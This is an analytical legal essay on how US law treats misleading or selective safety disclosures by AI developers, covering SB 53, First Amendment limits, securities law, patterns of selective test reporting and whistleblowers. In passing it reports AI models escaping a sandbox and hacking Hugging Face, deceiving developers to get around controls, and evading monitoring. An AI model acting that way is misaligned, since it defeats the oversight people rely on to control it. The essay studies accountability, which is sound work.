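In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

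OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI acknowledged that the tests were indirect and that it had no definitive way to measure it.

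The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

The good-faith exception would cover only part of this dispute. SB 53 penalises a large developer for making a misleading statement about following its framework and, separately, for not following it, but the exception applies only to statements. If a judge adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still argue that its claim of compliance was honest and reasonable, but that argument might not excuse the missing safeguards. To defend their absence, OpenAI would have to persuade the judge that its own reading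 was correct. A judge might also ask whether the explanation in the release report clarified the framework or changed it, because SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification.

The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the state doesn't appear to have sought a penalty from any developer under SB 53.

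SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the law didn't require the company to tell the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

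KQED concludes that the exclusion for evaluations applied to OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the models deceived the company and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the gap a mistake.

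OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such escapes, and that other developers may have had them too. Much of the old gap therefore remains, because a developer can lose control of a model and say nothing without violating SB 53's reporting rules or Rule 10b-5(b).

California pursued OpenAI by other means. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena over the incident (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the state sued in November.

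### Two records of the same system

Even if California rarely seeks penalties, the mandatory reports may become evidence in other cases. Pao and colleagues argue that a developer now creates two records about the same systems. The reports that the new laws require tend to be specific, while the company's statements to investors and customers tend to be broader and more flattering. If the two don't match, regulators and plaintiffs can use the reports to challenge the statements, much as investors used internal and regulatory records against Cruise.

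They give the example of a developer whose transparency report describes an incident-reporting procedure that covers only one family of models. The chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust reporting of any significant incident involving *all* AI systems that customers build on those models.

The report is accurate, and "robust" alone would probably be puffery. But the executive has claimed that the procedure covers customers' systems, and the company's report suggests that it doesn't. An investor would no longer need a former employee to show that the statement was untrue, but would still have to prove materiality and scienter. A bank that chose the model partly because of the promise could complain to a state attorney general. If the procedure dealt with catastrophic risks, California could also invoke SB 53.

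The developer would answer that its transparency report was public, which would help it more against investors than against customers.

Confidential reports offer no such defence. Suppose a developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that one of its internal models can often evade monitoring, and the next week tells investors that its monitoring is effective. No outsider can correct the claim to investors, and the confidential report shows what the company knew at the time. A state attorney general could demand that report in an investigation, and New York's act requires the new office to consider sending such summaries to the attorney general.

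Pao and colleagues advise companies to document the basis for each claim before making it, which would make claims more reliable. But they also warn about words such as "all" and "every", and a company could respond by replacing a precise claim with a vague one. That would lower its legal risk but tell readers less.

### Punishing speech and forcing it

The First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so developers can challenge these laws in court. The outcome depends largely on whether the speech is commercial (roughly, speech that promotes a product or service). In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. States can therefore punish a half-truth on a product page without raising a serious free-speech problem.

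Falsehoods elsewhere have more protection. Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime. Fraud remained punishable, but the government couldn't ban this kind of lie just because it was false.

SB 53's ban also covers noncommercial speech, and this could be its weakest point. A fine for an executive's essay arguing that AI will never escape human control would be much harder to defend than a fine for the same claim in a product launch. The good-faith exception would protect most essayists, but an executive who sincerely held an unreasonable view would have to rely on the First Amendment.

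The First Amendment limits when the government can force a company to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, which most people wouldn't know to ask about. The Supreme Court held that a state can require an advertiser to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

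Under *Zauderer*, the state can thus correct a half-truth before anyone relies on it. The Ninth Circuit later applied the same lenient test to requirements that serve other purposes. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let a city require phone shops to tell customers about limits on exposure to radio waves.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows a limit to that leniency. A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued to block the law. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It found that the reports were not commercial speech and that the state was making companies take positions on contested political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a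 law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and held that this part of the law would probably fail. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part.

A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and report that risk to the state. This requirement seems uncomfortably similar to a law about catastrophic risk assessments.

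Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably distinguish it from both cases. Whether a model helped testers make a nerve agent is a factual question about a product, unlike whether a post is hateful. The developer also sets its own thresholds and summarises its own assessments, whereas X had to describe its policies using the state's categories. But a developer that considers catastrophic AI risk a fantasy still has to explain how it manages that risk. Its assessment may also depend on judgements that experts dispute, which makes the "purely factual and uncontroversial" standard hard to meet. The law is probably easier to defend where it requires developers to report results than where it requires their opinions about those results. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

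The closest AI case concerns another California law, A.B. 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law while its challenge continued. Pao and colleagues report that a judge in the Central District of California refused on March 4, 2026, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. xAI has appealed.

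That reasoning would help the state defend SB 53, since safety results are also relevant to a model's reliability. But the judge decided only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and the appeal goes to the Ninth Circuit, which reversed a similar refusal to suspend a law in X's case. Customers may also have a more obvious use for information about a model's training data than for an assessment of whether its developer could lose control of it.

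### Is a system card advertising or science?

A system card doesn't look much like an advertisement, since it can run to hundreds of pages, describe experimental methods and admit failures. But in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's informational pamphlets as commercial speech, including one mostly about venereal disease. The company had admitted that the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to its products, and it had an economic motive for mailing them.

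In *Kasky v. Nike*, the California Supreme Court defined commercial speech broadly. Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, some of them to university presidents and athletics directors. The court considered the speaker, the audience and the content, and classed the statements as commercial because a company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers. By that test, most of a system card would be commercial speech. A developer would object that Nike was running a public relations campaign, while a system card is a technical document for researchers, some of whom will use it to criticise the company.

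*ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), which protects scientific conclusions, bears on that objection. ONY made a drug to help premature babies breathe. A rival manufacturer had paid for a study, published in a medical journal, which found that fewer babies died when given the rival's drug. ONY sued for false advertising, alleging among other things that the study left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which ONY said would have undermined the comparison.

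The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal. It held that scientists don't commit false advertising when they draw conclusions from genuine data on a disputed scientific question, provided they describe the data and methods accurately. Other scientists can answer them in print, and judges are poorly placed to settle the dispute. The rival's distributor could also publicise the article's findings, as long as it didn't misstate them.

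A developer could rely on *ONY* to defend "we conclude that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons" if its card accurately described the tests behind that conclusion. The court's treatment of the omitted hospital data also suggests that a scientific report doesn't have to include every result a critic would want to see.

But the analogy is imperfect. The study in *ONY* had been peer reviewed, and its authors had disclosed their funding and some of the weaknesses in their method. A developer reviews its own system card, and outsiders often can't repeat the tests because they lack the unrestricted model or the questions. They also can't easily rebut a conclusion in print if the company never released the evidence against it. *ONY* also assumes that the data are described accurately, so it would give little help to a developer that described one round of testing as the whole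 experiment.

A scientific conclusion can lose its legal protection when a company uses it in an advertisement. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), the Fifth Circuit upheld an order against companies that had told customers that a rival's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. The companies argued that scientists disagreed about this. The court answered that *ONY* didn't protect their claims because they had made them in marketing material.

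A system card is therefore probably both advertising and science, and courts would do better to classify its statements individually than to classify the whole document. "The model refused 99% of harmful requests" is a factual claim about a product, and calling it research shouldn't protect it if it is false or misleading. A discussion of what a strange result might mean for future models deserves more protection. The overall conclusion, such as "catastrophic risk is low", is the hardest to classify, because researchers debate it on scientific grounds while customers and investors may treat it as an assurance.

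### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The December 2025 executive order that led to the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would need to persuade a court or rely on powers Congress has given them. The FTC's proposal is about models' answers, so it doesn't obviously cover SB 53's reports.

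As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have overridden either act, and the Carnegie report, published on November 10, describes California as still putting SB 53 into practice. If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard at least as strict as SB 53's, the act allows California to let developers follow that standard instead.

The effect of any federal statute on misleading safety claims would depend on its wording. If it displaced only laws written specifically for AI, developers could stop publishing the reports that SB 53 requires, but anything they did publish would still have to satisfy section 17200 and the other general consumer laws. If it displaced every state law as applied to the risks of AI models, the state suits against OpenAI could be blocked too. Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 are federal law and would still apply under either version unless Congress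 changed them.

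## Applying the rules to selective safety reports

The developer whose model failed its first round of biosecurity tests is hypothetical. Researchers have tried to measure how completely real developers report their tests, but they can see only what a developer publishes. They can identify gaps in the record, but can rarely tell whether the developer left out a bad result.

### What audits of safety reporting have found

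*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twelve published tests of what their flagship models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model, and only three published any evidence that their safeguards worked. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this overstates the decline in disclosure because the researchers replaced more than half the questions and made some of the others stricter.

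Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap between capabilities and risks exists for commercial reasons, since good capability results help sell a model and disclosing risks could lead to lawsuits. They did not test this explanation, but interviews with developers give it some support. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said that on environmental impact, companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

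The same researchers graded 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for their detail on bias, privacy and other social impacts. Developers averaged 0.77, and outsiders who evaluated the models averaged 2.64. The comparison puts developers at a disadvantage because outsiders publish only on the topics they have studied. The study also left out severe risks such as biological weapons.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did look at those risks in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which include describing in full how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

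Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the researchers added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. Readers of Google's chart could see that the model had improved, but not how it compared with experts. The experts' scores came from other researchers' papers, so a specialist could have looked them up.

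The best evidence that developers report their results selectively concerns capability scores, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous models' answers. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

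To see how much this practice could raise a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper.

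These studies show that developers have a reason to report selectively and that outsiders would struggle to notice, but none documents a developer hiding a failed safety test.

### Five patterns of selective reporting

Whether selective reporting is unlawful depends on whether the developer made a statement, whether the omission makes it misleading, to whom the missing fact matters, and who can sue.

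#### Only the tests the model passed

Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and the model passes eight. "The model passed our safety tests" is arguably a lie, legally, because most readers would take it to mean all of them. "The model passed the following eight tests" is accurate. It is probably also lawful under the heading "Selected results", since the Ninth Circuit held in *Rigel* that a company need not publish every safety result from a trial. It becomes a half-truth under the heading "Results of our safety testing", because readers would assume that the list is complete.

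The developer could correct the half-truth by writing, "We ran ten tests, and the model failed the two on self-harm and cyberattacks." The self-harm result matters most to parents, so a state attorney general would have a good case if a product page left it out. The cyberattack result matters to businesses that give the model access to their systems, and to investors if it could delay a product or bring in regulators.

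Developers can be just as selective in reporting outside evaluators' work. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports and found that only seven specified the evaluators' access to the model, computing power or time. System cards often mention outside evaluators without explaining their methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The statement "An outside laboratory found no serious problems" would mislead readers if the laboratory had two days and a restricted version of the model.

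*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer may press an evaluator to leave a near miss out of a public summary because it did no harm. A near miss can still be material, because it may reveal a weakness that will cause harm next time.

#### The best of several runs

Suppose a model passes a safety test 30% of the time, and the developer runs the test five times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A developer that reports only the best run can therefore usually write "the model passed", even though the model fails 70% of the time.

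How badly a selective report misleads readers depends on what they would otherwise believe. Suppose half of all models are reliable and pass the test 95% of the time, and the other half pass 30% of the time. A reader who sees "passed" and assumes a single run should put the chance that the model is reliable at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If the reader knows that the developer ran the test five times and would report any pass, the chance is only 55%, barely above the initial 50%. If the reader learns that the model passed exactly one run in five, the chance falls below 0.01%, because a reliable model would almost never fail four runs out of five.

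The developer would correct the half-truth by stating, "The model passed this test in one of five runs." If it fixed a fault after the fourth run, it should say so, because the earlier failures are then weaker evidence about the released model.

Investors would find scienter easier to prove here than in most omission cases, because somebody normally has to look at all five results to pick the best. Materiality would also be easier to prove if the developer's safety framework barred it from releasing a model that failed, because the launch would then have depended on the one run that passed.

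The success rate for a single attack attempt can make a model look safer than it is under repeated attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared public information on ten models and found first-attempt success rates for seven of them, but rates for 100 attempts for only two. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). "Attacks succeeded 2% of the time" is accurate, but a bank that expects persistent attackers needs the rate for 100 attempts.

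#### A different version from the one released

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download, which later ranked much lower. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the people who run the ranking said it should have been clearer. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the version in the ranking matches the one the public gets.

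The same thing can happen with safety tests for innocent reasons. A developer may keep training a model until shortly before launch and have no time to repeat every test, even though further training can weaken the model's refusals. A developer may also test a model with filters that some customers can switch off. If the released version differs enough from the tested one to count as another model, "We tested this model for biological risks" could be plainly false.

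The developer could write, "We ran these tests on an earlier version and repeated only the cyber tests on the final one." It would have trouble arguing that expert readers don't care about such details, because the checklist that Reed and colleagues used includes the exact version tested and the safeguards active at the time.

An investor would probably need evidence that the released version was less safe, since the difference might otherwise be immaterial. The FTC wouldn't need that evidence, because under its substantiation rule it could argue that the developer had no adequate evidence about the product it was selling.

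#### A commitment the developer has weakened

Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached a danger threshold. Some said their decision would now depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first, with a C+.

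A developer that openly publishes a weaker policy doesn't mislead anyone by publishing it, but it can mislead people if it keeps repeating the old promise. Suppose a developer amends its framework to say that it will pause only if its main competitors do. Its chief executive then tells an interviewer, "We'll pause if our models become too dangerous." This is a half-truth because it leaves out a condition that may never be met. The executive could correct it by adding "as long as our competitors pause too". Under SB 53, a large developer must publish such a change within 30 days.

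Investors are poorly placed to enforce this kind of promise. A pause would stop sales, so shareholders may welcome the news that the company is less likely to pause. If the share price rises when the truth comes out, they have no loss to sue over. The broken promise matters more to the public and to customers who chose the developer for its caution. California could still sue under SB 53 if the promise concerned catastrophic risk.

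#### Nothing at all

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. Only four agents came with safety tests of the agent itself rather than the model underneath. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections, and only four responses contained substantive comments.

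*Macquarie* rules out most investor claims over such silence, and the FTC would have to prove that the silence was unfair. SB 53's duty to publish often won't apply, because the law generally covers the company that trained a model, not one that built an agent on top of it, and nearly all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models.

Silence is riskier for a developer that has promised to publish its evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that promises relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification "will be shared publicly". If a developer makes such a promise and then publishes nothing about a model that did badly, a reader could reasonably take the silence to mean that there was no bad result. A large developer covered by SB 53 could also face a penalty for not following its own framework.

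The table applies the four questions to each pattern.

| Pattern | Is there a statement? | When does the omission mislead? | To whom is it most likely material? | Who could sue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the tests passed | Yes | When readers would think the list is complete | Customers exposed to the danger; investors if it threatens the business | Investors, the SEC, the FTC, states |
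| Best of several runs | Yes | When readers would think the result is typical | The same, especially if the release depended on a pass | Investors, the SEC, the FTC, states |
| Different version tested | Yes | When the versions differ in ways that could affect safety | Customers, who use the released version | The FTC and states most easily; investors and the SEC if the difference is material to the business |
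| Weakened commitment | Yes, if the developer repeats the old promise | When the new conditions could defeat the promise | Customers who value caution; often not investors | States, including California under SB 53; the FTC if the promise helps sell a product |
| Nothing published | No, unless an earlier promise or claim covers it | Only if the silence implies something or makes an earlier statement misleading | Depends on the hidden result | California and, from 2027, New York if a report was due; the FTC if the silence is unfair; section 11 investors if SEC rules required the fact |

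"Investors" in the first three rows includes buyers under section 11 only if the statement was in a registration statement.

### Silence and boilerplate

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from disclosing new risks and from investigating them. He is writing about injury lawsuits, where a developer's own test results can become evidence against it. He defends these suits but thinks they aren't enough on their own. He wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers look for risks and reduce them.

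His point about investigation is more worrying, because a developer that hides a bad test result at least knows about the danger, while one that never runs the test may not. Deception law makes developers that advertise safety less tempted to skip tests, because the FTC can act against a claim that has no tests behind it, but it does nothing about a developer that neither tests nor makes claims.

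*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal risk. It cites aviation, where software makers must keep detailed records that regulators can audit, and research on nuclear power, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability. The argument is sound for developers with good results, but much less reassuring for a developer whose model has just failed.

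A legal duty to publish helps only if the penalty for not publishing is large enough. Suppose a full system card carries a 1% chance of a $200 million loss in court. The expected cost is $2 million, twice SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, so a developer that cared only about legal costs would rather pay the penalty. Developers have other reasons to publish, including demand from customers. In the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks.

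Another option is a legal "safe harbor" for reports made in good faith, which Reuel and colleagues suggest could ease developers' fear of lawsuits. SB 53's good-faith exception already works somewhat like this. But the protection would have to exclude deliberately selective reports, or a developer could publish only its best run and claim immunity.

Lawyers might also keep the system card but replace its specific findings with vague warnings. "The model failed two of ten tests" could become "models may behave unexpectedly in some circumstances". This is a realistic concern, although after *Alphabet* the vaguer sentence could itself mislead investors, because the company knows that the failures have already happened. *Alphabet* helps only if the developer mentions the danger at all.

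Rules about what reports must contain would help more. Reed and colleagues found that each of the three reports contained useful details that the others lacked, so developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying each other. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes requiring a developer's model card, rules for users and licence to agree with each other, which would make selective disclosure harder to sustain. It also warns of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes measurements that look reassuring but have little to do with safety, and a longer report would not prevent that.

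### Unsettled science

Critics of enforcement can fairly say that judges shouldn't decide what a safety test proves when researchers can't agree. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, mean a model is safe. If so, the main weakness of many reports is poor reasoning that any reader can see, and *Omnicare* doesn't make a company liable for that alone.

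Even experts can find it hard to choose a test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test about virology. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. o3 scored 44% in that format and o1 scored 35%. A court would struggle to decide which format measures danger better, but it could easily see that OpenAI had named the format it used and that the creators published their recommendation after OpenAI's report.

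Most questions in a half-truth case are of this easier kind. A judge can find out how many times the staff ran a test, which version of the model they tested and when they learned the result, without deciding whether the model is dangerous. For example, the best-of-five developer misled its readers about the number of runs, regardless of how good the test is.

Industry custom wouldn't settle the matter either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which tugboat operators breached their duty of care by not having a working radio receiver, even though few tugs had one. That was a negligence case, but in a deception case the judge would ask what readers understood. Still, a published checklist could be useful evidence of what experts expect a report to contain.

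### Harm to people who never bought anything

If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will own no shares in the developer and may never have used its products. Securities law would compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price. The money would come largely from the company, and so partly from its other shareholders. Critics of such cases complain that "everything is securities fraud", a phrase popularised by the columnist Matt Levine, because almost any corporate disaster also lowers the company's share price.

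Deception law is clearly inadequate for compensating victims, who would need the injury suits that Ramakrishnan studies. It is more useful for getting accurate information out before harm occurs. An investor who makes a developer correct a misleading safety report also informs regulators, insurers and everyone else who reads the correction.

The mismatch still affects which omissions anyone pursues. Investors' lawyers will look for statements that moved a share price, and attorneys general will look for claims that reached voters' children. A misleading sentence about biological weapons in a system card may be neither, although it could matter more than both. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is the main exception, but nobody has tested it in court yet.

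### Finding out what is missing

A half-truth is hard to detect because the published part is true. Outsiders would normally check a test by repeating it, but few do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Most of the results concerned abilities rather than safety. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, and 96.5% of the results analysed lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

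This problem is worst for private investors, because they normally need specific facts before they can demand any documents. Regulators can demand records before they have such facts, but they still need a reason to look, and an ordinary system card that reports eight passed tests doesn't give them one.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal records can supply it, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed, but their independence varies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for a broader report on several developers and let METR publish it without their approval. METR still acknowledged that some supporting context was missing from that report and that the public version didn't mark every omission.

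### Whistleblowers and the complaint about OpenAI

The people most likely to know about four failed runs are the staff who ran them. The SEC encourages them to come forward by paying them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Its rules also ban companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation.

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to a whistleblower award. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC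 doesn't appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

The complaint was about whether OpenAI employees who knew of a misleading safety claim could safely report it. It did not accuse OpenAI of publishing one. Being a private company would not have been a defence, since the SEC had used the same rule in 2023 against Monolith Resources, a private energy company that required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

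Protection against retaliation has more gaps. At listed companies, now including Anthropic, federal law protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. Staff at private companies such as OpenAI generally don't have that protection. A separate federal law can protect them, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An OpenAI tester who complained only to a manager could therefore have less protection than an Anthropic tester who did the same.

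Both federal laws protect reports of securities law violations, but not reports of danger alone. If a developer accurately describes a model that appears dangerous, a tester who thinks the company should not release it has no securities violation to report to the SEC. SB 53 covers some of these cases because it also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

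A company's written whistleblowing policy may matter less than how it treats people who speak up. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's policy reasonable marks but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Staff who own shares in their employer also have a financial reason to keep quiet, since a successful complaint could lower the share price.

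A tester who comes forward has to connect the test log with something the company told investors. The tester may know that the model failed four out of five runs but not have read the announcement that it passed, and whoever wrote the announcement may never have seen the log.
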